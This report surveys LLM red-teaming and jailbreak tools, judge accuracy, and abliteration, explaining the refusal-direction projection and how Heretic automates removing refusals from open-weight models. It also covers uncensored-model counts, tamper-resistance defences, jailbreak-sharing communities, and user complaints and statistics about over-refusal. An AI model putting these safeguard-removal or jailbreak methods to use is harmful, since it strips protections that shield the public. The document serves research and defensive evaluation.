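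Added safeguards also affect a model's score. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, used garak to attack GPT-3.5 with and without NVIDIA's guardrail software. Against one class of attack, the model scored 76 percent for robustness on its own and 95 percent when the guardrails checked its inputs and outputs.

### How garak and PyRIT differ

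garak is built for breadth. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage, false information and other failures. Unless the user narrows the selection, a scan runs every active probe with the detectors recommended for it. It collects five replies to each prompt by default and prints the share that failed, so its success rate counts attempts and not goals.

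This suits someone who wants to know which of many familiar weaknesses a model has, but the results need interpretation. In one of NVIDIA's examples, ChatGPT failed many more of the tests that hide instructions in encoded text than an older GPT-3 model did, probably because the older model could not decode most of the text.

A PyRIT user normally starts with a goal, such as getting a company's assistant to reveal a customer's address. The user chooses an attack, adds converters if they might help, and sets a scorer's criteria for success. The attack can run over many turns and adapt to the replies. This process requires more decisions than a garak scan, but it can test for a danger specific to one product, for which no ready-made probe exists.

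Garak and PyRIT have become more alike. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues described garak as mostly a set of fixed prompts, but it now also has adaptive probes, including one for TAP. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT as a framework for security professionals and machine-learning engineers. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT* package page, it now includes a command-line scanner for repeatable tests and a graphical interface for manual attacks.

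garak and PyRIT are both under active development. garak's package page lists version 0.18.0, and PyRIT's lists 1.2.1. Rubinlake's profile *Garak* records three releases between May and September 2026 and a commitment by NVIDIA to keep contributing and to retain the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The companion profile, *PyRIT*, dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 4 September.

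Frequent updates matter most for fixed prompts, which become less useful as developers train models to refuse them. 0DIN's *Probes* page offers packs that add newly disclosed jailbreaks to garak. A statement that a model "passed garak" therefore means little unless it specifies the garak version, the probes used and the test date.

### Benchmarks, larger collections and commercial services

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are primarily benchmarks. Each supplies a standard set of harmful goals and a standard way to score replies, so researchers can compare attacks or defences on equal terms. EasyJailbreak rebuilds published attacks from common parts, which makes it easier to test the effect of changing one part.

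*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a larger collection that handles images as well as text and can run many attacks in parallel. Wang, Chen and colleagues count 37 attack methods in OpenRT, against 18 in HarmBench, 11 in EasyJailbreak, nine in PyRIT and four in JailbreakBench. They include only methods from peer-reviewed papers and count variants of a method once, so the totals understate what some of the tools can do.

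A large collection is useful because models resist some attacks well and others hardly at all. RedQueen, a multi-turn method, succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast on 1.5 percent of goals, while X-Teaming succeeded on 90.5 percent. A tester who had used only RedQueen would have underestimated the model's vulnerability. For the same reason, the average success rates that Wang and colleagues report, such as 23 percent for GPT-5.2 and 13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, are a poor measure of the danger from an attacker who can try every method and keep the best one.

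Promptfoo is aimed at companies that build applications on top of models. Users describe an application and its tests in a configuration file, and the program generates attacks tailored to it. They can rerun the file whenever the application changes. OpenAI says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies are Promptfoo customers. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo (Security Boulevard, *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents*, 2026). Promptfoo promised to keep maintaining the open-source version. The deal gives OpenAI control of a tool that customers use to test OpenAI's own models, although they can at least inspect the open-source code.

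Commercial platforms often run the same attacks as the free tools. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, uses PyRIT (Microsoft, 2025). NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor, which Rubinlake lists as in early access, runs garak's probes and detectors. OpenAI's *Red teaming* page describes a managed service for large customers with more support for coordination, review and reporting. Companies pay mainly for that support and to avoid running the software themselves, so a commercial test is not necessarily harder than a free one.

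### What packaging changes

Running several attack tools on one computer can be difficult because they often need incompatible versions of the same supporting software. In *BlackIce*, Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2025) put 14 of them, including garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and CleverHans, into a single container, a ready-made software environment that runs on an ordinary computer or in the cloud. They modelled it on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with conventional hacking tools preinstalled. CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox were so incompatible with newer tools that each needed a separate environment inside the container.

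Kaplan and colleagues, of the AI red team at the data company Databricks, packaged 14 tools in one container to help the many organisations that have no such team. Users start the container and can run all the tools from one command line. They no longer each have to work out which versions are compatible.

A newer approach lets an AI agent operate the tools. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent from their company, Dreadnode, that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses among more than 45 attacks and 450 transformations, runs them and writes a report. In their test on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, about 85 percent of the attacks succeeded, and nobody had to write any code.

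They say this reduces weeks of work to hours. Microsoft made a similar claim for PyRIT in 2024. ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems* reported that the company had generated and scored several thousand malicious prompts in hours instead of weeks. Both claims come from the products' makers, but both could be true. PyRIT sped up running and scoring the prompts, while Dreadnode's agent also chooses and assembles the attacks, which Dheekonda and colleagues describe as slow work in PyRIT.

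Packaged attacks can work about as well as specialist versions. In Dou and Yang's test, PyRIT's version of Crescendo succeeded on 87.5 percent of the 200 requests and AJAR's on 91 percent. AJAR succeeded on 22 requests that PyRIT missed, and PyRIT on 15 that AJAR missed, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who had never read the Crescendo paper could therefore have jailbroken this small 2024 model on most requests by selecting PyRIT's built-in version of the attack.

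This applies to attackers as much as to testers. OpenAI tells users of its managed service to submit only systems they own or have permission to test, and the operator of a hosted service can close an account that breaks the rule. Someone who downloads garak or PyRIT faces no such check. The main remaining barriers are the target's defences and the skill needed to choose a suitable attack and recognise a real success.

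### Three kinds of judge

A framework can run thousands of attacks overnight, far more than anyone will read, so its conclusions depend on the judge.

**Keyword rules** search the reply for particular words. Some look for forbidden content. Others look for phrases such as "I cannot help" and count the attack as a success if none appears. These rules are fast and cost almost nothing, and a user can see exactly what produced each verdict. But a model can refuse in words that are not on the list, or agree politely and then say nothing useful. Brokman and colleagues found that small differences in punctuation caused some wrong verdicts.

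**Classifiers** are models trained on replies that people have labelled. They can recognise a refusal or a harmful answer in unfamiliar wording and apply the same standard each time. They become less reliable when replies differ from the training examples, for instance when an attack makes the target answer in code or in another language.

**Language-model judges** are general chat models with written grading instructions. They suit unusual goals because the user only has to describe what success means. They can also explain their verdicts. In PyRIT, they can answer true or false, choose a category or give a score on a scale. However, their verdicts can change with the wording of the instructions. Brokman and colleagues describe one judge that checked whether the target had a certain safety mechanism but overlooked that the target had resisted the attack. In the test described earlier, Gao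 found that some chat models also miss most true successes.

These differences make it hard to compare attacks even within one framework. Dou and Yang kept each attack's original grading instructions, and Crescendo's differed from the others, so they warn against using their figures to rank the three attacks.

In a multi-turn attack, the judge's verdict also determines when the attack stops. If the judge wrongly scores the second turn as a success, the conversation ends there, and testers can't tell from the log whether the fifth turn would have produced a real one. If it misses a real success, the attack continues and may waste queries or provoke a refusal.

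### When most reported successes are false

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts against a well-defended model and 20 truly succeed. The judge catches 90 percent of true successes and wrongly flags 5 percent of failures as successes.

- Of the 20 successes, it flags 18 and misses 2.
- Of the 980 failures, it flags 49.
- It reports 18 + 49 = 67 successes, of which 49 (73 percent) are false.

The reported attack success rate is 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate of 2 percent. The judge's error rates are low, but failures outnumber successes by 49 to 1, so the small share of failures it wrongly marks as successes outnumbers the true successes. If none of the 1,000 attempts had succeeded, the same judge would still have marked about 50 as successes.

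The usual margin of error accounts for chance in the sample of attempts, but not for incorrect verdicts. For 67 successes in 1,000 attempts, it gives a range of about 5 to 8 percent, which excludes the true figure.

The judge's errors can also hide progress. If the developer halves the number of true successes from 20 to 10, the reported number falls only from 67 to about 59. Against a weak model, the same judge undercounts successes instead. If 600 of 1,000 attempts succeed, it correctly labels 540 as successes and wrongly labels 20 failures as successes, so the reported number is 560.

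A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here s is the share of true successes the judge catches, and f is the share of failures it wrongly flags. In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) gives the true rate of 2 percent. The correction is very sensitive to f when successes are rare. If the tester estimated f at 4 percent, the corrected rate would be 3.1 percent, and if the estimate were 6 percent, it would be 0.8 percent. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5 percent to within one percentage point requires about 1,800 hand-labelled failures.

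With so few reported successes, it is easier to read all 67 flagged replies, which would remove the 49 false alarms and leave 18 real successes, close to the true 20. A second judge could do some of this work. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 16 of the 18 real successes and only two or three of the false alarms. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second would add little.

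### Four scanners in 2024

Brokman and colleagues at the technology company Fujitsu measured such errors by running garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four models and labelling more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the tools' verdicts. Giskard, from a company of the same name, tailors its attacks to a description of the application. CyberSecEval, from Meta, mainly tests whether a model writes insecure code. The table shows the results against GPT-4o, counted by attempt.

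| Scanner and type of attack | Prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| garak, jailbreaks | 802 | 55% | 16.8 |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreaks | 251 | 49% | 14.3 |
| PyRIT, jailbreaks | 310 | 9% | 8.9 |
| Giskard, jailbreaks | 90 | 8% | 3.1 |
| garak, text for the model to continue | 2,852 | 11% | 13.2 |
| Giskard, text for the model to continue | 100 | 26% | 11.2 |
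| garak, code generation | 252 | 65% | 15.2 |
| CyberSecEval, code generation | 757 | 20% | 19.8 |
| PyRIT, multi-turn attacks | 20 | 45% | 16.9 |

The margin of error here reflects wrong verdicts by the judge. In three rows, it roughly equals or exceeds the reported success rate, so the true rate could be near zero or about twice the reported one. In the worst case across all four models, garak's judge misclassified 37 percent of the successful attacks of one type. PyRIT and Giskard, which used language-model judges, were more reliable overall than the two scanners that matched fixed patterns.

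The first four rows also show how much a result depends on the tool. All four scanners tried to jailbreak the same model, and their reported success rates ranged from 8 to 55 percent. Judge error explains part of the gap, but the scanners also used different attacks and goals. A buyer could not tell whether a product with a 9 percent result was safer than one with a 55 percent result unless the same scanner had tested both.

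The figures no longer reflect the current tools. garak had about 20 pairs of attacks and judges at the time, nearly all of them fixed. Entries in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests* show that by September 2025 its developers were maintaining detectors that use a language model as the judge. Better judges do not make old and new results comparable, so if a model's score changes between two versions of a scanner, the tester has to rejudge the stored replies to find out whether the model or the judge caused the change.

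### Whether the answer would work

The 2024 comparison tested whether a judge agreed with human labels. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) evaluates whether a reply that looks harmful would help anyone, because a model can respond to a dangerous request with confident, detailed instructions that are wrong.

Researchers collected 154 replies from models that, when given a choice, answered a harmful request with deliberate errors instead of refusing. They used the replies to compare five existing types of judge with their own method, Sequential Epistemic and Action-Level Validation (SEAV), which splits a reply into steps, checks each step against web sources, and checks whether the steps are in a workable order.

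Another test used 137 harmless how-to guides. For each one, the researchers prepared two versions with the steps reordered, one that would still work and one that would not. A good judge should keep its verdict for the workable version and change it for the other. The last two columns cover only the guides that each judge had accepted in their original order.

| Judge | Deliberately wrong replies counted as successes | Verdict changed, workable order | Verdict changed, unworkable order |
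|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model | 58% | 27% | 72% |
| Language model with web search | 57% | 13% | 82% |
| StrongREJECT | 96% | 0% | 2% |
| JADES | 79% | 11% | 16% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 82% | 8% | 17% |
| SEAV | 42% | 10% | 61% |

StrongREJECT grades a whole reply against fixed criteria, while JADES breaks the request into smaller questions and grades the answers. Neither was very sensitive to the order of steps. The language model with web search seems better than SEAV at detecting an unworkable order, but it had initially accepted only 60 of the 137 guides, compared with 136 for SEAV.

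SEAV still accepted 42 percent of the deliberately wrong replies when it ran on Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind all the judges in the table. When it ran on GLM-5, it accepted 18 percent. Wu and colleagues did not check that every reply was wrong, so some of the accepted ones may have contained correct instructions.

The researchers also applied SEAV to replies that four existing data sets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench, 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix and 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz, but none of 77 from JailbreakQR. The samples are small, and disagreements between two ways of judging do not prove that the original labels were wrong. But the results suggest that a published success rate can greatly overstate how often an attacker gets something usable.

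SEAV matched the human labels on 91.6 percent of 262 replies and StrongREJECT on 92.0 percent, although StrongREJECT had done worst on the deliberately wrong replies. A judge can therefore closely match human labels of whether a model complied and still be poor at detecting incorrect answers.

A tester should choose from these measures according to the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to know whether a model follows its rules should count any attempt to answer a forbidden request, even a useless one. An estimate of the danger to the public should give more weight to whether the instructions work. For some requests, such as those for chemical or biological weapons, Wu and colleagues accept that any response other than a refusal should count as a failure.

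Checking whether instructions work takes much more time and money than giving a simple verdict. SEAV uses about eight model calls and five web searches per reply, so judging 1,000 replies one after another takes roughly $200 and nine hours. Wu and colleagues suggest using a cheaper judge first and SEAV only for uncertain or high-risk replies, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that a judge like SEAV could help attackers by identifying which jailbreaks produce instructions that work.

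## Programs that remove refusals from open-weight models

The tools described so far leave the model unchanged and search for an input that gets past its refusals. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can instead change the model itself to remove the refusals. Plainly worded requests then work without a jailbreak.

### What holding the weights allows

A company that hosts a model can screen requests and replies with safeguard classifiers, keep records of what users ask, and close accounts. These measures don't protect a model running on someone's own computer. The user can leave out the classifiers, so the only protection left is the refusals trained into the weights.

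The user also controls everything the model reads, including the start of its own reply. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested prefilling, in which a model continues from a fixed, agreeable opening. On a standard set of harmful requests, prefilling raised the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 13 to 20 percent. The share rose from 15 to 30 percent for a much smaller Llama model, but editing the weights worked far better than prefilling.

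### Training on data without refusals

The older way to remove refusals is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Someone takes an ordinary collection of questions and answers, deletes every exchange in which the answer is a refusal, and trains the model on the rest. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found eight scripts that delete refusals by searching for stock phrases, 227 in all, such as "adhere to ethical guidelines". They also identified 161 datasets with refusals removed and 398 with harmful answers added.

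Of the 562 fine-tuned models whose descriptions gave details, 523 were made with methods that adjust only a small set of weights, which makes fine-tuning less expensive. Refusals can also weaken by accident. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that models became more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data.

### Projecting out one direction

The newer method needs no training. It relies on the refusal direction, which Ball and colleagues measured by comparing a model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Kuo and colleagues build on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on this one direction, so that subtracting it is enough to make a model comply. The subtraction is a projection:

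h′ = h − α(h · r)r

- h is the model's internal activity at some point in the network, as a list of numbers.
- r is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1.
- h · r measures how far the activity lies along that direction.
- α sets how much of it to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it.

Suppose r and h have only two numbers each, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5). Then h · r = 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. If h were (4, −3), it would already have no component along r, so the projection wouldn't change it. This is why the edit can remove refusals and leave most other abilities alone.

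The edit can go into the weights, where it affects every later request. People who do this call it abliteration. In Kuo and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration raised the share of harmful requests answered from between 5 and 13 percent to between 85 and 97 percent, depending on the test set. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 68 to 67 percent.

These success rates overstate what a single edited model can do. The researchers made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it, but someone who publishes an edited model has to choose one. On a model with an added defence, the version that had done best on other requests answered 58, 84 and 8 percent of the three test sets, compared with 73, 96 and 93 percent for all 96 versions together. Five well-chosen versions did nearly as well as all 96, so someone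 who keeps several can come close to the reported rates.

### What Heretic automates

Abliterating a model requires choosing which layers to edit, how strongly to edit them, and which estimate of the refusal direction to use. Too weak an edit leaves refusals in place, and too strong an edit damages the model. Until late 2025, making these choices took some knowledge of how language models work internally. *Heretic* (Weidmann, 2025) describes a program that makes them automatically.

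Heretic works much like the jailbreak searches, but it varies the settings for the edit instead of the prompts. It tries a combination of settings, counts how many harmful prompts the edited model still refuses, and measures how far the model's answers to harmless prompts have moved from the original's. It then uses these results to choose the next combination. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change in answers, and is zero if the two models give every possible next token the same probability. If the original gives two words equal chances, a divergence of 0.16 is like shifting them to 76 and 24 percent, and 1.04 is like shifting them to 97 and 3 percent.

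Weidmann compares three edited versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The original model refused 97 of 100 harmful prompts, and each edited version refused three. Heretic's version had a divergence of 0.16 from the original, and the two versions people made with other tools had divergences of 0.45 and 1.04.

Some models are harder to edit cleanly than others. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) measured divergences on harmless prompts from 0.043 to 1.646 for Heretic, and the models that Heretic changed most were generally also the ones that still refused most. Two simpler tools did less damage on average to mathematics test scores than Heretic did, so a low divergence on harmless prompts doesn't guarantee that every ability survives.

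### How much Heretic added to the supply

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts edited models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The researchers searched by keyword, went through everything 15 prolific producers had published, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 pages they found. GPT-5 rejected 30 percent as irrelevant. The rest, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets. Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human ones, so the error rate is unknown.

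The first models made with Heretic appeared in November 2025. The last row of this table follows from the row above it.

| | 22 months before Heretic | 4.5 months after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original models per month | 89 | 338 |
| Producers so far | about 640 | over 1,055 |
| New producers per month | about 29 | about 92 |

Heretic may have nearly quadrupled production, and the timing gives this some support. The tool accounted for no models in October and 132 in November, more than half of that month's output. The models also carry its name, so the link does not rest on dates alone. About half of Heretic's users published more than one model, compared with 25 to 31 percent of people who used fine-tuning.

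But production by other methods rose too. Heretic's share was 54 percent in early 2026. If that held for the whole period, Heretic accounted for about 183 models a month and other methods for about 155, up from 89, so other methods would account for roughly a quarter of the increase. Some of those 155 may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21 percent of all originals have no indication of how they were made. Not all of the 183 are additional, because some Heretic users would have used an older tool if Heretic had not existed.

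The figure of 89 is also a poor baseline because it averages nearly two years in which production may have been growing anyway. Lin and colleagues, whose count includes copies, found that new uncensored models rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, so output just before Heretic was probably above 89. Models that disappeared from the site before the researchers collected their data are also missing, which would lower the early figures more than the recent ones.

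Heretic probably caused much of the jump, but less than the raw comparison suggests. Monthly figures for the six months before its release would be a better test, especially alongside the number of ordinary open-weight models released each month, since each new release is another model people can edit.

### Why copies outlast takedowns

Most people run a compressed copy of the model, not the original file. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces that to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. People other than the original producers compress the models and publish the copies under their own accounts, in several formats for different software. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for each original, and only 24 percent of producers also published copies.

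Removing an original model leaves its copies in place, and no site can delete a file that someone has already downloaded. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites.

The number of copies per original varies widely around this average, however. One producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of the copies, an average of more than nine each. The other originals average fewer than two, and an obscure model might well vanish with its producer's account. Three accounts made 52 percent of all copies, so acting against them would remove far more models than acting against three producers, at least until others took over the copying. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says that the account's 936 copies survive elsewhere, but doesn't say how many are still available.

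### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic was released, so the extra models made with Heretic cannot have started the acceleration.

10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43 percent of the applications, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models, Dolphin, powers 30 percent of the applications, mainly because Ollama's catalogue includes it. This is good evidence that developers choose what is easy to install, but weaker evidence that easier installation caused the growth, because the study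 did not compare these applications with ones built on ordinary models, which may have multiplied just as fast.

The researchers classed 411 of the applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were meant for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that the missing safeguards would have blocked. They classed the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent, followed by security tools and document processing at 16 percent each. A published application is not evidence of harm, and most have few users. The 1,643 projects averaged about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Paid services also run on these models, as the next section describes.

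### Two counts that measure different things

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face in July 2025. They started with about 1,200 models already known to be uncensored and a similar number known to have safety training, then trained a classifier on how models and datasets derive from one another. A model trained on a toxic dataset, for example, is probably uncensored even if it isn't described that way. To check the results, they gave 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 models labelled uncensored. These models answered 69 percent on average, compared with 23 percent for models labelled as having safeguards.

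| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models published | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Models that never had safety training | included | excluded |
| GitHub applications | 229 | 1,643 |
| Classed as malicious | 14 (6%) | 411 (25%) |

Lin and colleagues' figure of 11,598 is higher than 10a Labs' 3,471 mainly because it includes copies. Without them, it falls to 2,951. The totals in the table are similar partly by coincidence, since the studies cover different periods and use different definitions. Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks safeguards, including those whose developers never added any, while 10a Labs counts only deliberately altered models.

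The broader definition greatly affects the download figures. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but ten models account for nearly half of all downloads. Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most popular with almost 20 million, is an ordinary base model that never had refusals to remove.

The two figures for malicious applications differ for other reasons. The share depends heavily on who judges the projects and what they count as malicious. Lin and colleagues had two people read each project, and the 14 they flagged were all for adult role-play or storytelling, a category that included a chatbot imitating Hitler. 10a Labs did not check its labels against human ones and included hacking tools in its definition, though attackers and professional testers can use the same security tools.

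### Why people want them

Producers often state a purpose in a model's description. In Lin and colleagues' sample, 44 percent advertised uncensored content in general, and 30 percent advertised role-play on adult themes, such as sex or self-harm. Smaller groups offered unrestricted programming help (807 models), offensive security (413) and medical advice or anatomy (390). Ordinary models are more likely to refuse questions on these professional subjects, even from people with a legitimate reason to ask.

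Over-refusal is a common complaint. Weidmann quotes users who say that Heretic's models answer sensitive questions the originals reject, and are no less intelligent. Lu and colleagues' tests with innocent prompts show that the complaint has some basis, but the problem varies. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, the unmodified Llama models refused at most 0.5 percent of a set of everyday instructions.

Researchers also use these models. Heretic can plot how a network represents harmful and harmless prompts, which helps people study how models work internally, and attack researchers have used models it produced to train models that write jailbreaks. However, the stated reasons for using these models don't reliably show how they are used. "Uncensored" is also a selling point, and a label such as "general" doesn't indicate what a user will ask for.

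### Training models to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make refusals survive editing. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates a fine-tuning attack during training, then adjusts the original weights so that the model still refuses after the attack. SEAM instead arranges the weights so that training the model on harmful answers ruins its general ability.

Both defences are designed for attackers who use fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues also tried abliteration and added their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates that attack during training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered after each attack.

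| Defence | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---:|---:|
| None added | 77% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

Each defence helps most against the attack used to train it, and none comes close to stopping either attack. TAR's result also varies between experiments. In another experiment with the same model and test set, abliteration succeeded on only 26 percent of requests. But that version of TAR had cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68 to 47 percent, so some of its apparent safety came with a large loss of capability.

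Hossain and colleagues ran a broader test, with nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. StrongREJECT scored replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. At least one kind of tampering pushed each model above 0.74. TAR, one of the defences, lowered the highest score for Llama-3-8B from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model had lost more than half of its general ability before any attack. Because StrongREJECT often accepts confident but wrong answers, the scores are better evidence that refusals failed than that the replies were useful.

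Some defences work against a weak attacker. The Booster defence lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a short attack in which only 2 percent of the training data was harmful. When Hossain and colleagues tried a full attack, every version of the defence left the score at 0.82 or higher. They cite a review that found the same pattern across the field, where developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning but outside testers usually break them within a few hundred.

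### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving dangerous information out of the training data keeps a model from revealing it. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without texts related to biological weapons. One filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the main training data. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless.

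The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the filtered subject. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power was no barrier. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data might be one, because the dataset and tests they used, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make.

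Filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breakers, the defence that acts on internal activity, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. Because filtering removes only knowledge, an attacker can still strip a filtered model's refusals, and the model will then try to answer with whatever it knows. Filtering therefore offers little protection against insults or sexual content, which need no specialist facts.

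Two later projects refined the method on smaller models, using medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more knowledge of related biology. The effect of filtering grew with model size. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

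In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed documents during training. Every 50 steps, they used these documents to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and one with both filtering and the weight adjustments needed 2.09 million.

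That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text. It is also far below the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, though the two studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which can improve quickly as the model adapts to the style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. The models also differed in size, subject and training. Nobody yet knows how much fine-tuning a filtered frontier model would withstand.

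*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. For language models, the current evidence favours filtering over any attempt to protect refusals after training, but only for specialist knowledge and only for future models, since the models people have already downloaded learned from unfiltered data.

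## How jailbreaks and access are shared and sold

Anyone can download an uncensored open-weight model, but the strongest models run only on their developers' servers. To misuse one of those, a person needs a jailbreak that still works and an account to send it from, both of which people give away or sell.

### Prompts that cost nothing

Research code and red-teaming frameworks are one free source of attacks. People with no research background also swap jailbreaks on forums, chat servers and websites that collect prompts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked this exchange from December 2022 to December 2023 in *Do Anything Now*, named after an early prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt websites, and counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, largely based on users' labels.

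Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted only one. Another 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days, and the most prolific, a Discord account, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families were small, lasting about 42 days and shared by an average of two accounts. The few large ones lasted about 208 days and reached seven sources. New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other to keep it off public sites to avoid detection. A developer who watches only public sites will therefore see some jailbreaks months late.

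The researchers then tested 55 prompts from the largest families on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules covered. With these prompts, GPT-3.5 answered 69 percent of the time on average. Five prompts succeeded in more than 95 percent of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. GPT-3.5 also answered 41 percent of the questions without a jailbreak, since the set included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material. The earliest prompt may not have worked on the live product for the whole time it was online, because these tests used fixed versions of the models from March 2023.

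OpenAI's November 2023 update stopped most of the prompts, with about 71 percent now succeeding in less than a tenth of attempts. But it blocked particular wordings better than the ideas behind them. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48 to 86 percent.

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 jailbreaks and other weaknesses from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological manipulation worked much better than technical tricks, and success on one model didn't reliably predict success on another. The total is hard to compare with the larger, earlier counts because the study covered five months instead of a year and used a language model to filter the posts, so it doesn't show that people now share fewer jailbreaks.

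*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreaks in real conversations were not much more complex than ordinary messages and had not become more complex over time. It suggests that users are stuck at a certain level of complexity while safeguards improve. The result could also mean that simple jailbreaks still work, so users don't need to write complicated ones.

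The places where people share prompts also change. Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the best-known forum of this kind, in December 2025, and PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that its members had no warning. The forum had supplied 225 (16 percent) of the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection, so even in 2023 a ban would have left most of the supply untouched.

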